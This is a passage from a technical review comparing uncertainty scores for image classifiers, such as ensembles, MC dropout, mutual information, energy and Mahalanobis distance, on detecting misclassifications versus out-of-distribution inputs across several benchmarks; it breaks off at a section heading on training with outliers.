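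Malinin and colleagues suggest that total uncertainty and mutual information perform alike when the ID images contain little ambiguity, because total uncertainty then consists mostly of disagreement. They expect mutual information to help more on ambiguous data. The near-ties on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, but the pattern is not consistent. Tiny ImageNet had the highest error rate, yet mutual information gave no advantage there on scene photographs.

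They also trained single networks to imitate each ensemble. One version learned only the average of the ensemble's predictions, while the other learned how the individual predictions were distributed. On CIFAR-100, the two were almost equally good at ranking errors, scoring 73.1 and 73.7 on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. For detecting scene photographs, the version that learned the distribution had an AUROC of 83.8% with mutual information, while the version that learned only the average had 73.8%, slightly below an ordinary network. Learning how the individual predictions differed therefore helped OOD detection much more than it helped find errors.

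A network trained to imitate an ensemble on familiar data does not reliably behave like the ensemble on other data. In a test with three spirals of points, the ensemble's members disagreed far from the training data, but the network had low mutual information in parts of that region. Malinin and colleagues fixed this by also training the network on the ensemble's predictions for a ring of points far from the spirals.

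### When disagreement makes detection worse

On larger images, ensemble disagreement can be worse than the entropy of a single network at detecting OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. On some sets, the FPR95 of mutual information, a measure of ensemble disagreement, was 30 to 40 percentage points worse than that of single-network entropy.

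The table gives the averages over all nine sets and the results for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, in per cent.

| Score | AUROC, all sets | FPR95, all sets | AUROC, iNaturalist | FPR95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 86.0 | 62.1 | 89.6 | 59.2 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 88.2 | 58.0 | 91.1 | 57.2 |
| Ensemble, average of the entropies | 88.1 | 57.5 | 91.7 | 52.3 |
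| Ensemble, mutual information | 83.5 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 90.2 | 43.4 | 92.4 | 40.1 |

The ensemble improved detection, but not by measuring disagreement among its networks. The average of the networks' individual entropies does not measure whether they agree, yet it did about as well as the entropy of their averaged prediction.

Xia and Bouganis explain the poor result through the formula for mutual information. Networks can disagree strongly only if each is fairly confident and they favour different classes. With K classes, the entropy of the average is at most log₂ K bits, so mutual information cannot exceed log₂ K minus the average entropy. In a two-class problem with an average entropy of 0.9 bits, at most 0.1 bits are left for disagreement. With 200 classes, the upper limit is 7.6 bits and seldom matters directly, but high individual entropy still tends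 to go with low disagreement. On most of the OOD sets, each network was already uncertain, so mutual information stayed low. (One sentence in the paper has average entropy lower on OOD images, but its results and the rest of the argument require it to be higher.)

They also compared ID and OOD images with the same average entropy and found similar amounts of disagreement between networks in both groups. Textures were an exception. The networks disagreed slightly more on them than on ID images, and the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction was a better score than the average of their individual entropies. ImageNet-O was another exception. Its creators selected images that a ResNet classifies confidently, so individual networks can make confident predictions that differ from one another. Mutual information was the best entropy-based score on that set.

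Xia and Bouganis argue that ensembles detect OOD images better than single networks because each network acts as its own OOD detector and the detectors miss different images. This could explain the improvement even if disagreement does not. For example, an ID image might have an entropy of 0.5 bits in both of two networks, while one OOD image has entropies of 0.2 and 1.8 bits and another has 1.8 and 0.2. Each network ranks one of the OOD images below the ID image, but both OOD images have an average entropy of 1 bit, so averaging ranks them above the ID image.

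Energy, −log Σ exp(z_k), keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Averaging energy over the five networks gave the best overall result, but not the best for every kind of outlier. On ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, it had an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 79.7% for the entropy of the average.

The contrast with CIFAR-100 may depend partly on how good the individual networks are. Malinin and colleagues' single CIFAR-100 networks had AUROCs of only 70.5% and 75.6%, which left more room for disagreement between networks to help, whereas single-network entropy already reached 89.6% on iNaturalist. Network quality cannot be the whole explanation, because single networks were even weaker at telling scene photographs from Tiny ImageNet, where mutual information did not help. The studies also used ensembles of very different sizes, 100 networks and five. Xia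 and Bouganis did not test how well their scores found ID errors, so their experiment does not show whether the two tasks conflict on ImageNet.

### Other ways to measure the spread

Mutual information is one of several measures of disagreement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six such measures on both tasks in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They applied each to MC dropout, a deep ensemble, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, and variational inference, which learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight. Every measure used the same predictions, so classifier accuracy could not explain the differences between measures.

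Two measures did especially well. The Wasserstein distance adds up how far the predictions lie from a central one. The generalised Hartley measure takes the lowest and highest probability that each class receives, then measures how much probability these ranges leave undecided between classes. With two classes, it is the width of the range. If three passes give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, both measures equal 0.8. If all three passes give 0.98, both measures are zero, as is mutual information, so neither can detect an unfamiliar input on which all passes agree.

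Wang and colleagues measured selective prediction by the accuracy on accepted inputs, averaged over all rejection rates, and OOD detection by AUROC. The results below are percentages averaged over the six methods.

| Measure | Selective accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | Selective accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 98.1 | 76.6 | 99.0 | 90.7 |
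| Wasserstein distance | 98.2 | 81.7 | 99.1 | 91.3 |
| Generalised Hartley | 98.2 | 83.0 | 99.1 | 91.7 |
| Entropy difference | 97.6 | 78.0 | 98.7 | 93.1 |

The entropy difference is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that the ranges of class probabilities allow. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, it was the worst of the six measures for selective prediction but the best for detecting CIFAR-10 images. The other measures in the table do not show this trade-off. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing mutual information with the generalised Hartley measure improved both selective prediction and the detection of house-number images, with a much larger gain in detection.

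Wang and colleagues point out that the differences in selective prediction are small partly because the classifiers make few mistakes. Their comparison leaves out MSP and total entropy, so it can show which measure of disagreement works best, but not whether any of them works better than ignoring disagreement.

### Dropout on ImageNet classifiers

*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that dropout helps with unfamiliar classes. The benchmark covers 484 public ImageNet classifiers, but the dropout test covers a much smaller group from the MobileNet and VGG families. It uses 30 forward passes, with predictive entropy as the score.

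For unfamiliar images, they used ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. They removed these classes and any broader or narrower versions of them, such as "bear" when ImageNet has "brown bear", which left 12,563 classes with 200 images each. For every combination of network and score, they measured each class's average confidence on 150 of its images and kept the other 50 for testing. They then sorted the classes by confidence and formed eleven test sets of 1,000 classes each, from the easiest for that combination to the hardest.

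Dropout detected the new classes better than softmax confidence did, especially in the easier sets. Galil and colleagues called it the most potent score they had tried for this task. Part of the gain came from using entropy instead of softmax confidence, since the entropy of a single ordinary pass also improved detection in most sets. Dropout still performed better than this simpler entropy score at most levels of difficulty.

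In a larger follow-up, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) again found that dropout improved on plain entropy, but described the advantage as slight. A few networks gained or lost a lot. MobileNets benefited more on the easier sets, and vision transformers benefited more on the harder ones.

These gains come from test sets built separately for each score, so dropout and softmax confidence are not tested on the same images at a given difficulty level. Galil and colleagues chose this design because classes selected for fooling softmax would give every other score an unfair advantage. The results therefore compare the scores on classes that are equally difficult by each score's own standard.

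Dropout generally helped less as the test sets became harder, and on the hardest sets, detection with softmax confidence was close to chance. One of the hardest classes is the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, an ImageNet class. Every network in the 2023 study classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Switching off random units probably does little here, because the remaining features still indicate a monarch.

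Dropout had the opposite effect on detecting ID errors. Galil and colleagues tested eleven networks in 2022, and dropout lowered every network's AUROC for detecting mistakes, by 0.7 to 2.3 points and by 1.7 on average. Some of the results follow, in per cent.

| Network | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 86.9 | 86.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
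| VGG-11 without batch normalisation | 86.2 | 83.9 |
| VGG-16 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
| VGG-19 | 86.5 | 85.1 |

Classification accuracy fell by at most 0.22 points, so the loss came almost entirely from a worse ranking. Dropout helped the same families of networks detect new classes but made them worse at detecting their own mistakes.

The cause of the ID loss is less certain. The comparison replaced one pass with 30 and also replaced MSP with entropy, and only the OOD experiments tested entropy alone. Malinin and colleagues found that entropy was worse than the highest probability at detecting errors with the same ensemble, so entropy could account for part or all of the drop. Averaging the passes and then using the highest average probability might have avoided it.

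A change of scale may also have contributed. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, report that temperature scaling "consistently and greatly" improved the ranking of errors in ImageNet classifiers. This conflicts with the small effect that Rabanser and Papernot found on CIFAR-100. In the 2022 study, scaling tended to worsen the ranking in networks with a fitted temperature above 1, and the networks that improved mostly had temperatures below 1. Averaging dropout passes usually makes the probabilities more even, somewhat as a temperature above 1 does, so it could also harm the ranking.

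Dropout's score in these experiments was predictive entropy, so the gains on new classes are not evidence for mutual information. The gains are compatible with the results of Xia and Bouganis, whose ensembles also improved when they averaged predictions but not when they used disagreement alone.

### Better networks and better scores

Galil and colleagues found the reversal surprising because networks that ranked their own errors well also tended to detect new classes well. Across all 484 networks, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.43 on a set of medium difficulty. Among the most accurate fifth of networks in the 2023 benchmark, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, depending on difficulty.

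These correlations compare different networks that use the same score, so we can't infer from them what happens when we change the score and keep the network. A network with better features may improve at both tasks, while a new score may use the same features in a way that suits only one of them.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The similarity to the best match serves as its confidence. With this score, the best version of CLIP detected new classes better than 96% of the other networks did, but CLIP models were worse than other networks at ranking their ID errors. Applying softmax or adding a trained linear layer greatly improved the ranking of errors but made OOD detection mediocre.

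In comparisons between methods, the same ones also tend to do best on both tasks. In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared eight algorithms on ImageNet images. The two that did best on both known and new classes were ensembles of ordinarily trained networks and MIMO, which trains several predictors inside one network.

Wang and colleagues' results for individual methods follow a similar pattern. The next table gives these results in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score.

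| Method | Selective accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked ensemble | 98.5 | 79.4 | 89.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.3 | 78.2 | 88.5 |
| Batch ensemble | 98.2 | 78.9 | 87.4 |
| MC dropout | 97.9 | 72.9 | 83.7 |
| Packed ensemble | 97.8 | 75.6 | 86.8 |
| Variational inference | 97.6 | 74.4 | 82.7 |

The masked ensemble, which gives each member a fixed selection of units instead of a random one, did best on both tasks. MC dropout did worse than the deep ensemble on both, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar images. Selective accuracy depends partly on how accurate each classifier is, so the first column does not measure ranking alone. These results are for scores based on disagreement, so they do not contradict the finding that dropout's predictive entropy can improve on a single pass. Dropout's performance may also vary with the number of classes, and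 some medical and brain-signal studies report different results for it.

### Scores based on a frequency

"Rate-based uncertainty" has no settled meaning. It could describe several scores that count how often something happens, but differ in what they count and when they count it.

The simplest is the share of passes that disagree with the majority, also known as the variation ratio. If f of T passes vote for the most common class, it is

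v = 1 − f / T

For example, if 24 of 30 dropout passes predict a cat, the score is 0.2. The score depends only on the most probable class in each pass, so a pass that gives that class 0.51 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99. If every pass gives an ID input the probabilities (0.51, 0.49), the score is zero, although the prediction has a 49% chance of being wrong if those probabilities are correct. An unfamiliar input also gets zero if every pass gives the same class a probability of 0.98.

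With 30 passes, the share of dissenting votes has at most 30 possible values, and many inputs tie at zero. Suppose 70% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs have no dissenting votes. Even if every other OOD input scores above every ID input, the AUROC is only 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.5 = 74%. Hofman and colleagues' zero-one measure of epistemic uncertainty, which has the same weakness, performed much worse than mutual information in their OOD tests. This is indirect evidence against counting votes, because the zero-one measure also depends on the probabilities when the votes differ. The comparisons of dropout and ensembles above tested entropy and other measures of spread, not the share of dissenting votes, so they give no direct evidence about this score on either task.

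Another frequency comes from training. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Moon and colleagues record how often the network classifies each training example correctly as training proceeds. Examples that it gets right early and consistently have a high frequency, while difficult ones have a low frequency. An extra term in the training loss then encourages confidence to follow the same order. For two examples with frequencies c_i > c_j and confidences κ_i and κ_j, the penalty is

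max(0, (c_i − c_j) − (κ_i − κ_j))

If the network has classified one example correctly 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, their confidences should differ by at least 0.30. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, the gap is only 0.05 and the penalty is 0.25.

The frequency guides training, but a new input has no training history, so the system still uses an ordinary confidence score when it makes predictions. The penalty directly addresses the ranking of familiar examples, which clearly connects it to misclassification detection. Its effect on OOD detection is less direct because no unfamiliar image enters the calculation. Moon and colleagues nevertheless report that the method helped with both OOD detection and the ranking of errors. An unfamiliar image could still get high confidence if its features match those of an easily learned class.

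In spiking neural networks, "rate" means how often a unit emits the brief pulses that units use to communicate. In a common design, the network predicts the class whose output unit fires most often within a fixed period. If that unit produces 40 of 50 output pulses, its share of 0.8 could serve as a confidence score. This share measures the strength of one network's prediction over time, not disagreement between separate networks, and nothing in its definition makes the winning unit fire less for an unfamiliar input. None of the dropout and ensemble comparisons above includes a spiking network, so their results on either task may not apply to firing rates.

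## Benchmarks that score the same models on both tasks

Most tests of dropout and ensembles compare only a few scores. Larger benchmarks run many scores on the same networks and test each one on both ID mistakes and OOD inputs. In most of these benchmarks, softmax confidence and similar scores are hard to beat at separating ID mistakes from correct predictions. The best scores for detecting OOD inputs vary more from one benchmark to another, partly because the benchmarks use different networks and different kinds of OOD data.

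### Softmax confidence across many kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues tested failure detection on six image datasets in their FD-Shifts benchmark. Two are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the other four contain tissue slides, wildlife-camera photographs, house numbers, and ImageNet images grouped into broad classes. For each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network and fine-tuned a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. They tested both networks on ordinary test images and, depending on the dataset, on corrupted images, unseen subclasses of the known classes, and new classes.

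The next table gives some results for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURCs multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because the share of inputs that the system should reject differs between rows.

| Test data | MSP | Dropout, mutual information | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 13.9 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 93.3 | 83.4 |
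| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 76.0 | 158 |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 238 | 244 | 219 |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 234 | 222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 494 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on all three kinds of test where the correct label was still among the known classes, but better on two of the three sets of new classes. Either MSP or its average over 50 dropout passes was the best score or close to it, except on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore called softmax confidence the best method overall. This conclusion depends on the mix of tests, so a system that mostly receives inputs from new classes could need a different score.

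They also concluded that OOD methods lose their advantage when the new classes resemble the known ones, with one exception on house numbers. Their results are less clear-cut. They count CIFAR-10 as similar to CIFAR-100, but Mahalanobis distance beat both the maximum logit and MSP there, scoring 219 compared with 226 and 238 (lower is better). On unseen animal species in the wildlife photographs, however, it did much worse than MSP, scoring 360 compared with 267.

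Averaging the softmax output over dropout passes lowered the convolutional network's AURC on ordinary test images for all six datasets, for example from 70.2 to 67.0 on CIFAR-100. Part of this gain came from higher accuracy. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, had a better AUROC than dropout for detecting mistakes on CIFAR-100. But its AURC was worse, at 72.7, because the dropout classifier made fewer mistakes.

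Dropout's benefit did not always carry over to shifted inputs. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the AURC from 0.95 to 0.86 on ordinary images but raised it from 9.77 to 18.2 on corrupted ones.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested whether mutual information is better for detecting new classes and the average entropy of the individual passes is better for detecting ordinary mistakes. Average entropy was generally better on ordinary images, as expected, but mutual information had no consistent advantage on new classes. On house numbers, mutual information was slightly better than average entropy with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 (535 compared with 544, where lower is better) but worse with those trained on CIFAR-10 (453 compared with 429). Mutual information also helped Malinin and colleagues' ensembles on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

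### A specialised detector on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares 18 methods on ImageNet, all starting from a pre-trained ResNet-50. Some methods make several predictions for each input. For these, the paper tests up to 14 ways of turning the predictions into a single score and uses the best one for each task.

Most methods came within 1.4 points of an ordinary network's AUROC for detecting mistakes. Two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, did considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate. Mahalanobis distance could not separate right predictions from wrong ones, but it was the best method for OOD detection.

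The OOD images were ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. This was a covariate shift, so the apparently complete split between the two tasks is weak evidence about new classes. Mahalanobis distance was also the only method tuned on these corruptions, at the same strength as in the test. Its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruptions one level stronger.

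Mukhoti and colleagues' method, which also measures feature density, came last on the corrupted images, with an AUROC of 67.5%. It had done well at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, so success on one kind of OOD input doesn't guarantee success on another.

In the benchmark, average entropy and mutual information ranked ImageNet images similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce both. This helps explain why switching between them often changes little.

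On ImageNet, corruption affected the detection of mistakes much less than it affected classification. At the strongest level, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting mistakes stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, this AUROC fell along with accuracy. The ranking of methods changed substantially between the two datasets on nine of thirteen tasks, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use only small images.

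### Probability for mistakes, geometry for strong shifts

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared a larger set of scores on small images. They trained VGG-13, a 13-layer convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader groups, and Tiny ImageNet.

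They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. The same images can therefore be in different groups for different training sets. House numbers, for example, are in the middle group for CIFAR-10 but the far group for Tiny ImageNet. As Jaeger and colleagues had recommended, they left misclassified ID inputs out of the OOD tests and tested them separately.

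Alongside AURC, they used a newer measure, AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. At each acceptance level, AURC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions, while AUGRC divides it by the number of all predictions. In the seven-input example with two OOD inputs, the number of accepted errors is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 as the system accepts each input in turn. Dividing each by seven and averaging gives an AUGRC of 0.27, compared with an AURC of 0.40. AUGRC reduces the effect of errors near the top of the ranking, which raise AURC sharply because the system has accepted few other predictions at that point.

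Many scores performed almost equally well, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores on each test and identified the group that was statistically indistinguishable from the best. The table lists the scores that stood out in these groups.

| Test | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ID mistakes | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, generalised entropy, two other entropies |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
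| Middle and far-OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

The scores for ID mistakes all use the class probabilities. Generalised entropy is a variant of entropy that gives more weight to small departures from certainty. The three scores that did best on VGG-13 under strong shift use the geometry of the final-layer features h:

- CTM is the largest cosine between h and any class's weight vector.
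- fDBD averages the distances from h to the decision boundaries around the predicted class, then divides by the distance from h to the mean of the training features.
- NNGuide multiplies energy by a measure of how similar h is to its nearest neighbours among the training features.

An input's features can differ in direction from typical ones without changing the class probabilities. In the earlier three-class example, an input has typical features of length 6 plus a component of length 8 at right angles to every weight vector. Its MSP stays at 0.9998, but its largest cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, so CTM flags it. This sensitivity can hurt on ID inputs, because CTM would also flag a known object with unusual but irrelevant features, even if the prediction is almost certainly right.

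Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks to how tightly their features cluster. In VGG-13 trained on Tiny ImageNet, each class's features lie close to their average, the averages are spread evenly, and each average points in nearly the same direction as the class's weight vector. The direction of an input's feature vector h is therefore a good indication of whether the input is familiar. Pearce and colleagues had already derived a similar even arrangement for the weight vectors.

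The transformer's features were less tightly clustered, so comparing them with a single direction per class worked worse. GradNorm and kernel PCA error do not depend on such a direction. GradNorm measures how much the last layer's weights would change if the network were pushed towards equal class probabilities, and kernel PCA error measures how poorly a compressed model of the training features reconstructs h. This explanation is plausible, but the two networks differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

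### Dropout and the number of classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also compared scores from a single pass with scores from 50 dropout passes. They concluded that dropout tends to hurt when there are few classes and help when there are many. The next table summarises their results as AUGRC, where lower is better. The OOD columns average the separate results they published for eight OOD sets.

| Training data | Classes | ID mistakes, one pass | ID mistakes, dropout | OOD, one pass | OOD, dropout | OOD sets where dropout was better |
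|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 159.8 | 160.8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100, broad groups | 20 | 145.7 | 144.6 | 244.5 | 244.3 | 4 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 205.2 | 204.8 | 4 of 8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 97.1 | 91.4 | 221.3 | 216.3 | 8 of 8 |

Dropout made detection of both ID mistakes and OOD inputs slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and better on Tiny ImageNet. On the two datasets in between, it helped a little with ID mistakes and made almost no difference on average to OOD detection, so it did not improve either task at the other's expense here.

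The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because each result is the best among several scores and training methods, chosen separately with and without dropout. For example, the best single-pass and dropout results for ID mistakes on CIFAR-100 came from networks trained in different ways. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that dropout captures epistemic uncertainty that becomes more useful as the task gets harder. But the published comparison names the training method behind each result and not the score, so the gain could come from averaging the predictions rather than from measuring their disagreement.

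These datasets also differ in more than the number of classes. AUGRC on ID mistakes was higher for the 20 broad groups than for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, so more classes did not always mean a harder task.

Other results do not follow the pattern. In FD-Shifts, averaging dropout passes improved the AURC from 10.1 to 6.93 even on the tissue slides, which have only two classes. Dropout lowered the AUROC for detecting mistakes in all eleven of Galil and colleagues' networks with 1,000 classes, although they used entropy as the score and measured only the ranking. The pattern is therefore better read as a description of these four datasets than as a rule for when to use dropout.

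### OOD inputs against right and wrong predictions

The usual OOD test groups the ID inputs a model classifies correctly with those it misclassifies. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, separated the two groups. They applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. They used eight OOD sets in four categories: near-OOD images, far-OOD images, "extreme" images of digits and clothing, and synthetic images such as those from a failing sensor.

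For each detector, they measured how well it separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs, and then from misclassified ones. On average, the second AUROC was about 10 points lower. The size of the gap depended heavily on the detector, as a comparison of MSP with two others illustrates:

- KNN uses the distance from an input's final-layer features to nearby training features.
- GRAM checks whether features in layers throughout the network are active together in the same combinations as on training images.

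The first three columns of results are Krumpl and colleagues' averages, in per cent. The last two are rough calculations from these averages, assuming 76% accuracy and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs.

| Score | Right vs wrong ID | Right ID vs OOD | Wrong ID vs OOD | All ID vs OOD | Right ID vs wrong ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 | 85.2 | 89.6 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 | 87.9 | 84.1 |
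| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 | 89.7 | 82.0 |

GRAM detected OOD inputs equally well whether the network had classified the ID inputs correctly or not. Its AUROC for detecting ID mistakes was 50.03%, no better than chance. This is close to what decision theory predicts for an ideal OOD score.

MSP was slightly better than GRAM at separating OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs. It did worse in the usual test, which separates OOD inputs from all ID inputs, because it gave many misclassified ID inputs low confidence, as a score for detecting mistakes should. The order of the three scores therefore reverses in the last column, which measures failure detection. GRAM is best for a system that should keep every ID input, but MSP is best if the system should also reject the network's mistakes.

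These averages weight all four categories equally, so half of each average comes from the two categories containing digits, clothing and synthetic images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Krumpl and colleagues note that GRAM was especially robust on these two categories, probably because it uses earlier layers as well as the last one. The comparison could look different on near-OOD images, which were hardest for most detectors.

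In the separate tests, all 21 detectors distinguished OOD inputs from misclassified ID inputs better than chance with the standard ResNet-50, which they could not have done if they only found the network's mistakes. Across all networks and detectors, the AUROCs against correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs had a rank correlation of 0.87, so a network and detector that worked well together on one test usually also worked well on the other.

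### Do more accurate classifiers detect OOD inputs better?

Vaze and colleagues reported in *Open-Set Recognition* (2022) that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes tend to detect unseen classes better. Krumpl and colleagues found this relationship only up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Below that level, accuracy and the AUROC for OOD detection had a rank correlation of 0.38, mostly because networks trained to resist adversarial attacks scored lower on both. Above it, the correlation was −0.082.

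The second figure makes the decline look smaller than it is. It appears to pool the results of all the detectors, and the large differences between detectors obscure the effect of accuracy. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives each network's average over all detectors and OOD sets. Across the 27 networks at least as accurate as the standard one, the rank correlation between accuracy and this average works out at −0.58. The table gives percentages for some of these networks.

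| Network | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 89.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

All nine networks with an accuracy above 79% had a lower mean AUROC than the standard network. But AugMix, which trains on several altered versions of each image, slightly improved both accuracy and mean AUROC, so higher accuracy does not have to mean worse OOD detection. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered the mean AUROC by 9.4. The training method therefore seems to matter more than accuracy itself. The mean AUROC is an average over all 21 detectors, so one of them may still work well on a network with a low mean.

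The results of Vaze and colleagues can still hold for the comparisons they made. Krumpl and colleagues point out that Vaze and colleagues compared different architectures and mostly used MSP or a few other basic scores. A better architecture may learn features that help with both tasks, but a new training method for the same architecture can raise accuracy while making the features less useful to a detector. Detection with MSP also improved steeply with accuracy at the lower end of the accuracy range. Krumpl and colleagues studied only ResNet-50 in detail, although a preliminary test on transformers supported their main findings.

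They also divided the variation in AUROC by source. The category of OOD images accounted for 34%, the interaction between detector and network for 21%, and the choice of detector alone for 7%. The interaction's share rose to about a third when they left out the near-OOD images. SCALE, a detector that rescales the network's activations, had the best average rank across the 56 networks but did poorly on some of them. Several detectors of this kind performed at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop and test them. A benchmark that uses only this network can therefore overestimate how well they work on others.

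### Contaminated test sets

Benchmark results also depend on whether the OOD images are really OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. Memos were the OOD class, but the data used to train the network and fit the detector included memos. The detector therefore rated them as familiar, which the test counted as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

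A trained class can be identified when a classifier with access to the labels separates it almost perfectly from the other classes, but detectors fitted only to ID data do badly. Balachandran flagged a test set if the classifier's AUROC was at least 95% and the detectors' AUROC was below 65%. In controlled tests, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

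The problem does not seem to be common in standard image benchmarks. Among 24 widely used pairs of datasets, the rule flagged only CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 trained on the first and tested on the second. This was a false alarm, because the pair has no leak. Instead, CIFAR-10's broad classes overlap with many of CIFAR-100's narrower ones in the network's features. A low AUROC can therefore mean either a faulty test set or a hard task.

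Contamination can also come from the OOD images themselves. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), cited by Balachandran, found that more than half of the images in some OOD sets for ImageNet show objects from ImageNet classes. If half of an OOD set were indistinguishable from ID images, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 75%, because it would rank that half at random. A score that correctly rated the ImageNet objects as ID would look worse than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO to avoid this problem.

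### Verdicts that depend on the reference sample

Many detectors learn what is familiar from a reference set of training images, and a different sample of images could change their verdicts. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by drawing 200 random resamples of the reference set and recording how much each input's score varied. They mainly studied a score based on the distance to the nearest class average. Leaving out a smaller term, they found that its standard deviation is approximately

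T ≈ σ / √n

where n is the number of reference images in the nearest class and σ is the spread of that class's features in the direction of the input. In one skin-lesion dataset, the largest class had 4,693 reference images and the smallest had 80. With the same spread, scores for the smallest class would vary 7.7 times as much.

A new reference sample would reverse a verdict about 16% of the time if the score is one standard deviation from the threshold, but only about 0.1% of the time if it is three standard deviations away. Benchmarks usually fit each detector to a single reference set, so they don't show which verdicts are likely to change with a new one. A verdict that stays the same across reference sets can still be wrong. An AUROC should change less than individual verdicts because it averages over thousands of inputs. Lee and Kang measured the stability of verdicts, so their results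 don't show that the ranking of detectors in a benchmark would change.

They compared 11 common scores with this measure of stability on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Nine of them, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, tended to rate an input as more suspicious when the verdict on it was more stable. Inputs far from the training data often lie in directions where the features of a class vary little, so resampling hardly changes their scores. Rejecting the most suspicious inputs therefore left inputs whose verdicts were less stable, on average, than those left by random rejection.

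Lee and Kang also tested five of the scores on ID mistakes, and the order almost reversed. On CIFAR-100, MSP had the lowest area under the error curve, at 0.019, against 0.045 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.059 for random rejection. The score that was best at avoiding unstable verdicts, which is based on how much the distances to neighbouring training images vary, was worse than random at avoiding mistakes, at 0.076.

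## Experiments that change the training

A training experiment changes one part of a network's training and keeps the rest the same, so it can help show why one score is better at catching mistakes and another at catching unfamiliar inputs. Comparing existing networks cannot show this, because they differ in many ways at once. In several training experiments, a change that greatly improved out-of-distribution detection made the network worse at separating its mistakes from its correct predictions.

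### Training on outliers

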